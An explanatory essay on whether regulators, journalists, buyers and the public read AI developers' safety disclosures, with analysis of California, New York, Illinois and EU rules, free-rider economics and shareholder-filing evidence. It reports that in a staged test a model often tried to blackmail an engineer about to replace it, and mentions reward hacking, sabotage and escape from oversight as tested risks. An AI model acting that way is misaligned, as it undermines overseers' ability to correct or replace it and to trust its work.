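# Do Outsiders Read and Act on AI Developers' Safety Disclosures?

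## What AI developers must publish, and the steps from publication to action

AI safety disclosures describe what a developer's AI model can do, how the developer tested it, what dangers it found and what safeguards it put in place. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first published them voluntarily. California made some of them compulsory in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics.

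Legislators justified these duties largely by their effect on people outside the companies. In the findings that open *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature claims that transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". Those benefits depend on outsiders reading the documents and acting on them. For example, a careful developer can win customers from a careless one only if some customers see the difference. Researchers have barely studied whether regulators, journalists, watchdog groups, buyers and the public read AI developers' disclosures, or whether anything changes because they do, so most of the usable evidence comes from fields where firms have had to publish facts about themselves for much longer.

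### The documents

A system card, which some firms call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is a typical example and is about 120 pages long. Its main chapters cover harmful requests, the risks when a model operates a computer or writes code by itself, alignment (whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend), the model's possible welfare, and reward hacking (passing a test by a trick instead of doing the task). The last chapter covers tests for catastrophic abilities, including help with biological and nuclear weapons.

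The most important conclusion in that card is that Anthropic released Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The decision appears early, at the end of the abstract, but the abstract gives the level only by name. Readers who do not know what Level 3 means must look further, and the test results behind the decision are in the final chapter. In a staged scenario, the model also often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. This result drew a lot of press coverage, but it is in the alignment chapter and the abstract does not mention it.

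Anthropic defines the levels in its frontier AI framework, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and handling catastrophic risks from its models. It typically contains thresholds, such as a given level of ability to help people make weapons, and the safeguards the developer promises to apply once a model reaches them. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, the framework applies across models and changes occasionally.

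The term "transparency report" comes from SB 53, where it means the document a developer must publish when it deploys a frontier model. A developer can comply by including the required information in its system card instead of writing a separate document.

### What SB 53 requires, of whom and when

California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, after a broader bill failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models, and then convened a working group to propose a policy framework. SB 53 adopts key elements of the group's report and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

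The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the EU uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming systemic risk and imposing heavier duties from 10^25 operations. Most of the Californian duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

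A large developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations that follow
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need in order to copy the model
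- the response to safety incidents
- the risks of using the model inside the company, including the risk that it circumvents oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. These items mostly describe the product, and the safety content comes from further requirements that apply only to large developers. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party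 evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework.

Two definitions considerably narrow what developers must publish. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control. A developer can therefore satisfy the act without addressing bias, privacy or the effect of long conversations on troubled teenagers, though many system cards do cover such topics. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff does not have to publish a transparency report on it. An earlier version of the bill included risk assessments of internal models in the public disclosures,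 but a later amendment replaced them with confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The developer must publish the framework and the transparency report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The act does not define this phrase. The adverbs describe how the developer must publish, so the natural reading is that a visitor to the site should be able to find the documents easily. The wording does not govern the order or emphasis of their contents. On that reading, a developer that prominently links to a 120-page file has complied even if the most alarming result is on page 90. A court might read the phrase more broadly, but the text offers little support for doing so. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

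### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a renegotiated text in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties repeat California's almost word for word, except that developers must describe their handling of the ten topics "in detail", which California does not require. A provision that matters more in the long run lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add publication requirements by regulation. The office could use that power to require a common form or a one-page summary.

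Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It copies the same core requirements and adds two more. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and each year they must hire an independent auditor to examine their compliance, then publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a "high-level summary" of the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, with some obligations starting a year later. The framework and audit duties are among the later ones. The Act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, which suggests 2027, but the report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028.

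The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its demanding part, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI, Safety and Security* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. When the Code came out, artificialintelligenceact.eu gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Signatories prepare a Framework and, for each model, a Model Report, mainly for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. They need to publish summarised versions only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and need not publish even those for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

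The Code's Transparency chapter, which covers a wider range of developers, comes with a Model Documentation Form, the closest thing to a standard questionnaire in any of the four regimes. Its intended readers are again officials, along with "downstream providers", the firms that build products on someone else's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, downstream providers should receive the documentation within 14 days, but publishing it is only recommended.

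| Instrument | Public | For an authority only | Fixed form? | Short summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Framework; transparency report | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | No, only fixed topics | Summaries of risk assessments, with no limit on length |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | As in California | As in California | No, but the state office may add rules | As in California |
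| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | As in California, plus redacted audit report | As in California | Partly: machine-readable summaries | As in California, plus a "high-level summary" of the audit |
| Code of Practice, European Commission | Summarised Framework and Model Report, where necessary | Full versions; incident reports; technical documentation on request | For model documentation, not for the public summary | Yes, where publication is necessary, with no limit on length |

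All four texts use the word "summary" (last column), but none enforceably requires a summary that suits a hurried reader. The state laws set no maximum length for the risk summaries and don't require them to appear at the front or use plain language. A summary of a 60-page assessment could fill ten pages and appear as chapter seven of a system card. All three state laws do ask for brevity in reports of critical safety incidents, which must include a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Those reports go to state officials and are exempt from public-records requests.

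### Standardised, highlighted and verified

Discussions of disclosure tend to conflate three properties that a document can have separately. A disclosure is standardised if it answers fixed questions in a fixed form, so readers can compare firms. It is highlighted if its key facts must be short, prominent or emphasised. It is verified if someone independent of the firm has checked it.

American food labels are standardised and highlighted, but the manufacturer supplies the numbers and no official checks them before the product goes on sale. A listed company's audited accounts are standardised and verified, but few people would call them highlighted.

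The Californian legislators declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law they passed makes reporting mandatory but only partly standardised. Every large developer must address the same topics, but each chooses its own thresholds, tests and vocabulary. Anthropic's "Level 3" and OpenAI's "High" capability category both trigger extra safeguards, but a reader cannot tell from the labels which of two models is more dangerous. The Illinois format rule will let software extract the summaries, which should help anyone comparing many of them, but it will not make companies run the same tests.

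None of the four regimes requires developers to highlight the findings themselves. Developers who open a card with its main conclusion do so voluntarily.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. The auditor examines whether the developer has met its statutory duties, which include following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. A clean audit would show that the company substantially followed its rules, but not that the rules were good or that the model is safe. California and New York require developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives developers a reason to be truthful, but it does not replace an independent check.

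These distinctions affect how well evidence from other fields applies to AI disclosures. An experiment in which a bold warning changed people's choices is evidence about highlighting, so its result applies poorly to a long document without highlighting. In a study of audited or inspected safety records, the inspectors may have caused the result.

### From publication to action

The public policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave the standard account of how disclosure is supposed to work in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They described an "action cycle" in which users change their choices because of new information, and the disclosing organisations notice and change their practices in response. They argued that the cycle works only when the information becomes part of the routines both sides already use to make decisions. Diners see a hygiene grade in a restaurant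 window while they are deciding where to eat, but a system card usually appears on the day of a product launch, when a company that might buy the model may have no decision to make.

Applied to AI, the cycle has five steps: a developer publishes a document, an outsider opens it, the outsider understands it, the outsider acts on it, and the developer changes something in response. Showing that each step happened requires a different kind of evidence.

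Anyone can easily check whether a card exists, whether it appeared by the release date and whether it covers the required topics. Much commentary on AI transparency stops at these checks, perhaps because the later steps are much harder to observe.

The best evidence of whether people open the disclosures would be server logs showing how many people visited, how long they stayed and how far they scrolled. The developers hold those logs, and none of the four regimes requires them to publish the figures. Researchers have obtained better evidence in other fields, such as corporate voting, where they have records of which shareholders open the documents sent to them before a meeting. Surveys are a poor substitute because people overstate how much they read.

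Finding out whether people understand a card requires a test. A researcher can give them the card and ask what it contains about a given risk, or which of two models had the worse result. Published accounts offer a rougher check. If a journalist writes that a model blackmailed someone in the real world when the card describes a staged scenario, the journalist or their source misread the card.

Each audience can act in different ways. A regulator can open an inquiry or demand more information. A journalist can publish a story, and a watchdog group can issue a rating or file a complaint. Buyers can choose another supplier or write a safeguard into the contract. Members of the public can stop using the product or press their representatives for stricter rules, but New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. In every case, it is hard to show that a disclosure led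 to the action. A letter from an attorney general that cites a page of a system card is good evidence. A fall in sales after an unfavorable system card is weaker evidence, because a rival may have launched a better product at the same time.

The last step is a discloser response, a change in the developer's conduct caused by the disclosure or by the reaction the developer expects. A company that fears a hostile headline may fix a fault before it publishes, so disclosure can work even if no outsider reads the document, and low readership does not prove that it failed. But if developers learn over several releases that nobody reads the cards, they have less reason to fix faults in advance. A company may also respond by changing only the document, with vaguer wording or fewer voluntary test results. Counting every response as an improvement would wrongly score such changes as successes.

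The number of readers needed for a disclosure to lead to action depends on who they are. Buyers exert pressure in proportion to their numbers, so if one customer in a hundred reads the card, the developer may never notice. A single journalist or watchdog who reads it carefully can be enough, because they pass the finding on to everyone else. Suppose 200 journalists and watchdogs could each read a given card closely, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them reads it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The probability could be far lower if people skip the card because they expect a colleague or a rival to read it.

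## Why each outsider may leave the reading to others

The figure of 87 per cent holds only if each of the 200 journalists and watchdogs decides whether to read without considering the other 199. Otherwise, some will free ride, leaving the work to others because they share the benefit whoever does it. How much they read then depends mainly on how the effort of reading compares with what the reader personally gains.

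### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that a voter who studies the parties' records gains from it only if her vote decides the election. That almost never happens in a large electorate, so even a little study takes more effort than it is worth, and Downs concluded that most citizens have good reason to stay ignorant. He made an exception for the "free" information that people absorb anyway, from conversation with colleagues or the radio in the car. Someone who heard about Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts on the news learned of them in this way, but would have to set aside time to read the 120-page card.

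The calculation is easier for company votes, because the gain is in dollars. Suppose a shareholder owns 0.01 per cent of a company, and a better result in a vote would add $10 million to its value, of which her share is $1,000. If her vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, then reading the proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before the vote) is worth about 10 cents to her, even if reading it would guarantee that she votes the right way. If her time is worth $50 an hour, that justifies only a few seconds of reading. Yet if 10,000 shareholders with stakes like hers owned the whole company, and each spent an hour on the document, they would use $500,000 worth of time to gain $10 million.

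The problem comes from what Downs called indivisible benefits, which everyone in the group receives, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore does best by letting the others contribute. Mancur Olson extended this reasoning from voters to groups of every kind in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a large group will supply too little of anything that benefits all its members unless someone forces them to contribute or rewards those who do. Small groups do better, partly because one member may have enough at stake to provide the benefit alone. For example, a fund that owns 5 per cent of the same company would gain $500,000 from the better result. If its votes had a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter, reading would be worth $5,000, which pays for a few days of an analyst's time.

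Safer AI is largely an indivisible benefit too. If a hospital's lawyer finds a fault described in a system card and persuades the developer to fix it, the developer's other customers benefit, and so do people who have never used the product.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The comparison with voting is too pessimistic in one respect. A shareholder needs many others to vote her way, but one person who finds a serious fault in a system card and publicises it may be enough. Diekmann (1985) analysed such situations as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

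Suppose N outsiders could read a card, and none of them can see what the others do. Each gains b if at least one of them reads it, and reading takes effort worth c, which is less than b. An outsider who knew that nobody else would read the card would read it herself, because b − c is greater than zero. If she knew that somebody else would read it, she would skip it and still gain b. Her best choice therefore depends on theirs, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

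The group would do best if exactly one member read the card. But everyone would prefer that member to be someone else, and strangers who cannot talk have no way of choosing. The only stable solution that treats them all alike is for each to read with a certain probability. Let q be the probability that any one of them skips the card. A person who reads gets b − c for certain. A person who skips gets b unless the other N − 1 all skip as well, so skipping is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

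b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N people skip the card is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Cost of reading, as a share of each outsider's gain | Chance nobody reads: 2 outsiders | 10 outsiders | 200 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 6% | 21% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| Over 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

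Adding potential readers makes it more likely that nobody reads. In the earlier calculation, each of 200 people had a fixed 1 per cent chance of reading, so doubling their number would have raised the chance that at least one would read from 87 to 98 per cent. Here each person relies more on the others as the group grows. When the effort of reading equals a quarter of the gain, each of two outsiders reads with a probability of 75 per cent, each of ten with 14 per cent, and each of 200 with about 0.7 per cent. Diekmann connected this result with "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968 after studying how bystanders leave an emergency to one another.

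The outcome is also wasteful. With ten outsiders and the same c, nobody reads the card 21 per cent of the time, and two or more people duplicate the work about 43 per cent of the time. On average, each outsider ends up with b − c, the same as if they had simply read the card themselves, so they gain nothing from having nine other potential readers.

Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that the chance of nobody offering rises with the size of the group even when only one volunteer has to do the work, for example because an editor picks one person from those who offer. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) derives the odd result that making failure more damaging makes it more likely that somebody will prevent it. By that reasoning, outsiders should read the card of a dangerous AI model more reliably than the card of a harmless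 one, provided they can tell which models are dangerous before opening the cards.

The problem is worse in the last row of the table, where c exceeds b. Reading is then not worthwhile even for a person who is sure that nobody else will do it, so nobody reads, however large the combined gain. Suppose 1,000 customers would each gain $500 from an investigation that costs $4,000. Together they would gain $500,000, but none of them would commission it.

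### What a short standard form would change

Suppose that catching a serious fault would be worth 40 hours of each outsider's time, and that reading a full system card takes 10 hours, or 25 per cent of that gain. If the developer also had to publish the main facts on a two-page standard form that a specialist could study in two hours, the share would fall to 5 per cent. With ten outsiders, the chance that nobody reads the disclosure would fall from 21 per cent to under 4 per cent.

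The form would not make it easier to check whether its contents are true. To check a developer's test results properly, an outsider may have to repeat the tests, which takes access to the AI model, computing power and skilled staff. If this takes 400 hours, ten times what each outsider would gain, nobody will do it, and shortening the document would not reduce the work. A standard form could therefore lead many more people to read a claim that none of them has checked. Making the developer pay for an audit, as Illinois does, spares outsiders some of this work. But the Illinois auditor examines compliance with the law and the developer's own rules, so someone who doubts a particular test result would still have to investigate it.

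A short form can also reduce the benefit of reading. If it has no box for the important finding on page 90 of the card, ten people may read the form, miss the finding, and think they have done their part.

### Where the game is too simple

In the game, all outsiders are alike, but real outsiders differ widely in how much effort reading takes and how much they gain from it. An insurer about to use an AI model to handle every claim has far more at stake than a student who uses it for essays, and a former safety researcher can read a card in a fraction of the time a general reporter needs. As in Olson's small groups, someone with a great deal to gain may read the card regardless of what the others do, so the real situation is better than the table suggests.

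One reader may not be enough. The first reader may misunderstand the disclosure, or understand it but have no audience. A developer can ignore one unhappy customer, and regulators may not act until several groups complain. If it takes five readers to get a response, a person who reads alone puts in the effort and gains nothing.

Outsiders can also communicate. Diekmann found that only a version of the game with free communication gave a definite answer about what a rational player should do. For example, a handful of watchdog groups could agree that each will read one developer's cards. Seeing what the others do is less useful than communicating with them. In Weesie's (1994) *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, players can watch each other, and each must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will act. Waiting is a problem for AI disclosures because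 a card often appears on the day customers start using the product.

People in laboratory versions of the game also volunteer more often than the formula predicts, though they still volunteer less as the group grows. The direction of the predicted effects is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

### Information that spreads freely

In the cases so far, an outsider who reads a disclosure gains only as much as everyone else. A trader or a newspaper may gain more by learning something first and profiting before it spreads, but this incentive weakens the faster the information spreads. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models the problem in a market where traders can pay to learn about an investment's likely return. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price, and other traders can then infer the news from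 the price without paying. If prices revealed everything, nobody would recover the cost of research, so traders would stop doing it. Prices would then reveal nothing, and a trader could profit by starting research again. The market can reach equilibrium only if prices reveal part of what the informed traders know, while random changes in supply obscure the rest.

A newspaper that lets a reporter spend three days on a system card faces a similar problem. Competitors can rewrite the story within an hour, and their readers then get the finding without buying the original newspaper. The newspaper earns something from being first, but probably much less than the finding is worth to everyone who hears it.

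The comparison is loose, because informed traders profit partly at the expense of other traders. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that prices cannot reflect all information, not that traders do too little research. The case that people do too little is stronger for safety findings, because someone who reports one rarely profits at anyone's expense, and most of the benefit goes to people who did none of the work.

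### Whether a few careful buyers protect the rest

Free riding does little harm if the free riders get the same protection as those who do the work. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that this happens in many consumer markets. A shop usually cannot tell which customers have compared prices, and writing separate contracts for the rest would cost too much. If enough customers compare, the shop has to offer everyone the terms that keep those customers.

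People had only guessed at how many customers must compare offers to keep a market competitive. Senator Paul Douglas, who led the campaign in Congress for the Truth in Lending Act, thought that 10 per cent of borrowers could police the market. Schwartz and Wilde derived a figure from firms' costs, using clothes dryers as an example. Each dryer costs the dealer $200, and overheads such as rent add another $200 per dryer at normal sales, so the competitive price is $400. Customers will pay $500 at most. If one dealer raises his price to $500, he earns $300 on each dryer before overheads but keeps only the customers who visit a single shop. If they make up two thirds of all customers, he just covers his overheads, because $300 on two thirds of his old sales equals $200 on all of them. If they make up less, he loses money. The competitive price therefore survives as long as at least a third of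 customers compare shops. In a survey that the article cites, 35 per cent of people who bought major appliances had visited two or more shops.

The one-third figure applies only to these numbers. If customers would pay up to $1,000, the dealer would earn $800 on each dryer and could cover his overheads with a quarter of his old sales, so three quarters of customers would have to compare. The more a firm can gain by exploiting uninformed customers, the larger the share of customers who must be informed to prevent it.

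Part of the argument applies to AI. A developer generally sells the same AI model to many customers, so a safeguard that careful buyers demand can protect careless ones too. Schwartz and Wilde also expected more competition where firms state their terms in a standard way, because shoppers who have learned to read one contract can read the next more easily. The same reasoning supports standardised system cards.

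But dryer buyers compare prices, which are easy to see. Schwartz and Wilde were less confident about contract terms, since firms may compete hard on price while hiding a harmful clause in fine print. For a market like the one for dryers, they proposed presuming that competition has failed to protect customers from such a clause if more than a third of those who compare prices ignore terms. A bad test result deep in a system card resembles such a clause but is harder to judge. Economists use the term "credence quality" for something a customer cannot evaluate even after using the product. A company may use an AI model for years without learning whether its safeguards against helping with weapons work. According to the article, no existing theory of how shoppers search covered such qualities.

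Large customers also negotiate their own contracts. A bank that reads the card closely may get extra monitoring for its own account, which the developer need not offer to anyone else. Informed buyers protect uninformed ones only if the seller treats both groups alike.

An even bigger obstacle is that many of the risks fall on people who are not customers. The careful buyer of a dryer protects other buyers without meaning to, by looking after himself. Someone choosing an AI model has no similar reason to protect the victims of a cyberattack or biological weapon that someone else creates with it, and may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Careful buyers could therefore push developers towards reliable answers and good data security while doing very little about catastrophic risk.

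Firms sometimes start competing over terms they had not competed over before. In the late 1950s, American car makers all printed their warranties in fine print and legal language, and apparently nobody explained the risks to customers. In the 1960s, the same firms began to compete over warranty coverage. Schwartz and Wilde used the case to warn legislators against intervening too early. AI developers might come to compete over safety in the same way, but drivers can learn the value of a better warranty when a gearbox fails, and AI customers may not get such clear evidence of what better safety is worth.

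### Readers with their own reasons

The dilemma disappears for anyone who gains enough personally from reading to justify the effort. Downs listed four reasons a rational person might still study politics: she may enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to sway other people's votes, or want to lobby the government. Most of these have counterparts among readers of system cards. Some researchers read them out of curiosity, and campaigners read them for material. Rival developers, a group Downs had no reason to consider, want to know how a competitor runs its tests.

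Other people are paid to read. Schwartz and Wilde pointed to magazines that rate cars and stereos, and proxy advisers sell voting recommendations to large shareholders. The state also pays officials to read. Downs described coercion by a central agency as the usual solution when everybody evades a shared cost, and a tax-funded regulator fits that description.

These intermediaries considerably weaken the case for pessimism, because a few of them can inform a very large public. Their private motives also affect what they pass on. Downs expected persuaders to supply only the facts that help their cause, so they can influence people without saying anything false. A campaigner may report the worst result in a card and leave out the safeguard that followed it. A reporter with space for only one item will choose a finding about blackmail over the developer's admission that it ran too few tests.

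Someone also has to fund the work. People subscribe to car magazines because they benefit personally from choosing a better car. Fewer people have that kind of reason to pay for ratings of how well a developer handles catastrophic risk. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety, has lapsed.

### Silence as bad news

Outsiders may be able to learn from what a firm leaves out, which takes much less effort than reading everything it discloses. The classic statements of this argument are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

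Suppose five developers have AI models that refuse 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of dangerous requests. Buyers pay more for a higher refusal rate, and they assume that any silent developer has the average rate of the silent group. If all five are silent, buyers assume 50 per cent, so the developer with 90 publishes its rate. The average of the other four is 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The average then falls to 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, and then to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 10 per cent. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

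If this worked reliably, legislators would have had little reason to make disclosure compulsory. It works only if publication costs nothing and the seller cannot lie, and these conditions often fail. In Milgrom's game, the salesman may conceal facts but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. The lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) add that buyers must know the firm has the information.

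The drawbacks of publishing can be enough to stop the process halfway. In practice, they include the work of testing and the risk of showing attackers where the weaknesses are. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer in the example as losing 15 points of refusal rate, the developer with 30 per cent stays silent, because publishing would raise buyers' estimate of its rate by only 10 points, from 20 to 30. The developer with 10 per cent also stays silent, so buyers assume 20 per cent for both and overestimate the worse one.

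Outsiders' doubt about what a developer knows is probably more damaging. When a developer publishes no result on whether its AI model would sabotage a user's work, outsiders cannot tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and hid a bad result. If outsiders treat silence as suspicious, a developer may even avoid testing, provided it thinks it can pass for one that never considered the question.

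A fixed form makes omissions easier to detect, because anyone can spot an empty box, while only a specialist will notice that a test is missing from a 120-page card. The state laws also help somewhat by requiring a developer that redacts material to describe what kind of material it was. They forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk as well, which is the closest they come to Milgrom's assumption that sellers cannot lie, but checking still takes outsiders time and effort.

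Even when developers use a fixed form, someone has to notice that a box is empty and think worse of the developer for it. But checking for empty boxes takes only minutes, so far more people have time to do it.

### The effect on the author

Writing a report may make a developer more careful even if hardly anyone reads it. A developer that must describe its tests for biological risk has to assign someone to run them. That person may find a problem with the product that the company might otherwise have missed, and a manager who has to approve the text may ask why nobody has fixed it.

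This is plausible, but it supports writing reports more than publishing them. A confidential report to a regulator would require the same work, and its authors might be franker.

Publishing a safety disclosure gives a developer a further reason to fix weaknesses, because outsiders might find them. Suppose a developer sees a 2 per cent chance that an outsider will find an embarrassing weakness in its card, and expects the discovery to cost it $50 million in lost business. It should be willing to spend up to $1 million to remove the weakness before publishing. The disclosure would then have led to a fix even though, in most years, no outsider would find anything. But the chance of discovery depends on outsiders reading the cards. If nobody reads several cards closely, the developer may lower its estimate to 0.1 per cent, and the fix is then worth only $50,000 to it.

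That estimate stays above zero because investigators and lawyers have a strong reason to read a card after an accident, even if nobody read it at launch. Since a published statement is also hard to withdraw, developers have a reason to be careful about what they write. The prospect of later readers can also lead them to write less, because a company can protect itself from a future investigator either by fixing a weakness or by describing it so vaguely that nobody can later prove the company knew.

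## Who opens and uses shareholder proxy statements

American company filings are an unusually good test of whether outsiders free ride as much as the theory predicts, because the government logs requests for them and a private firm records which shareholders then vote. The filing most like a system card is the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before a meeting. It describes the board candidates, executive pay and any proposals on the agenda. Few shareholders attend, so most who vote use a proxy card, which authorises somebody else to cast their votes as they direct.

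### What the rules highlight

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires emphasized text mainly on the proxy card, which shareholders sign to appoint someone to vote for them. Under Rule 14a-4, which FindLaw reproduces, the card must state in bold type whether the company's board is asking for the vote and, if not, who is. If a shareholder signs the card but leaves a box blank, the appointed person may cast that vote only if the card states in bold type how they will cast it, according to the SEC's *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C*.

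The wording suggests the SEC had two mistakes in mind. When an investor is trying to replace the board, shareholders may receive rival cards and could easily sign the wrong one. A shareholder who returns a signed but blank card may also believe she has abstained when she has voted for everything the board wants. In *J.I. Case v. Borak* (1964), the US Supreme Court said the underlying statute was meant to prevent managers and others from winning votes through deceptive or inadequate disclosure.

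Rule 14a-5 mostly requires proxy statements to be legible. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) set a minimum of 10-point type for printed statements, or 8-point for financial tables. Companies that deliver the statement electronically can instead use any format "readily communicated to investors" (eCFR, the government's online version of the code). Rule 14a-9 forbids false or misleading statements about material facts, including omissions that make the rest misleading. Hewitt (2015), in *Shareholder Activism and the Federal Proxy Rules*, notes that this rule applies even to an activist who approaches ten or fewer shareholders and is therefore exempt from the other proxy rules.

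Researchers cannot tell from ordinary voting records how much the bold type helps, because every proxy card must carry it. They would have to send some shareholders a card without it, or compare votes from before and after the requirement began. The main studies of how small shareholders vote compare ways of delivering the documents. The bold-type rule applies to all of them, so these studies are evidence about delivery and convenience, not about bold type. Experiments with shortened fund prospectuses come closer to testing the effect of presentation.

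### Counting the readers

The SEC logs each request for a document on EDGAR, its public database of company filings, recording the time, the document and the requester's internet address. The finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald asked for the logs in 2013 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC then began to publish them with part of each address masked.

Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests for annual reports between 2003 and 2012. Annual reports cover a company's business and finances, so they should interest more investors than proxy statements do, but the average listed company's report drew only 28.4 requests immediately after filing. Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018) quotes the paper as saying that this figure covers the day of filing and the day after, and that the median company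 had nine requests on the first day. Companies without publicly traded shares drew almost as many requests as listed companies, which suggests that few of the requests came from people choosing shares.

Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do not research companies' underlying finances. EDGAR's logs can't fully support that, because investors can get the same information elsewhere. The logs miss paper copies and, as Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, sources such as companies' own websites, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg. But company websites may not add many readers. General Electric's finance chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that people downloaded its 2013 annual report from its website only 800 times in a year, according to Advisor Perspectives, although small investors made up a large part of its shareholders.

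Separating people from computer programs is also difficult. The University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log*, the data page for Loughran and McDonald's study, classifies any address that downloads 50 or more documents in a day as a robot. This rule could exclude all the readers at an investment firm where everyone shares one address, while counting a program that downloads 40 files a day as a person. Even a correct count shows only that someone opened a document, not how much of it they read.

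The logs are better evidence of how unevenly people read. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015) found in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* that the average user visited only a few times a quarter, while a small group came almost daily and opened many filings. Traffic rose when companies corrected their accounts or announced acquisitions. Some regular users write for others. According to *Analyst Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, financial analysts used EDGAR for 24 per cent of their forecast updates, viewing eight filings on average, and those who used it made smaller errors than their peers. An investor who never opens a filing may therefore still benefit from it through an analyst's work.

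Software also reads filings. *How much is too much, how little is too little?* reports that robot requests rose sharply from 2008 while requests from individuals stayed flat. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that companies expecting many machine downloads made their filings easier for software to process and avoided words that it would score as negative. After a list of negative words for financial texts was published in 2011, companies with many machine readers avoided the words on that list in particular, which helps distinguish their response from a general change in style. These companies were responding to readers that Loughran and McDonald's count leaves out, but they may have changed only their wording.

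### Which funds look before they vote

The masked IP addresses still identify many large investors, because the SEC hid only the last of the four numbers in each address, and a big institution often owns every address that shares the first three. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2019) used this to follow 89 mutual fund families through 7,993 shareholder meetings at 1,565 companies between 2011 and 2017. The study counted views of a company's proxy statements from 30 days before the new one appeared until the meeting, along with any other filings by the company that the same computer opened on the same day.

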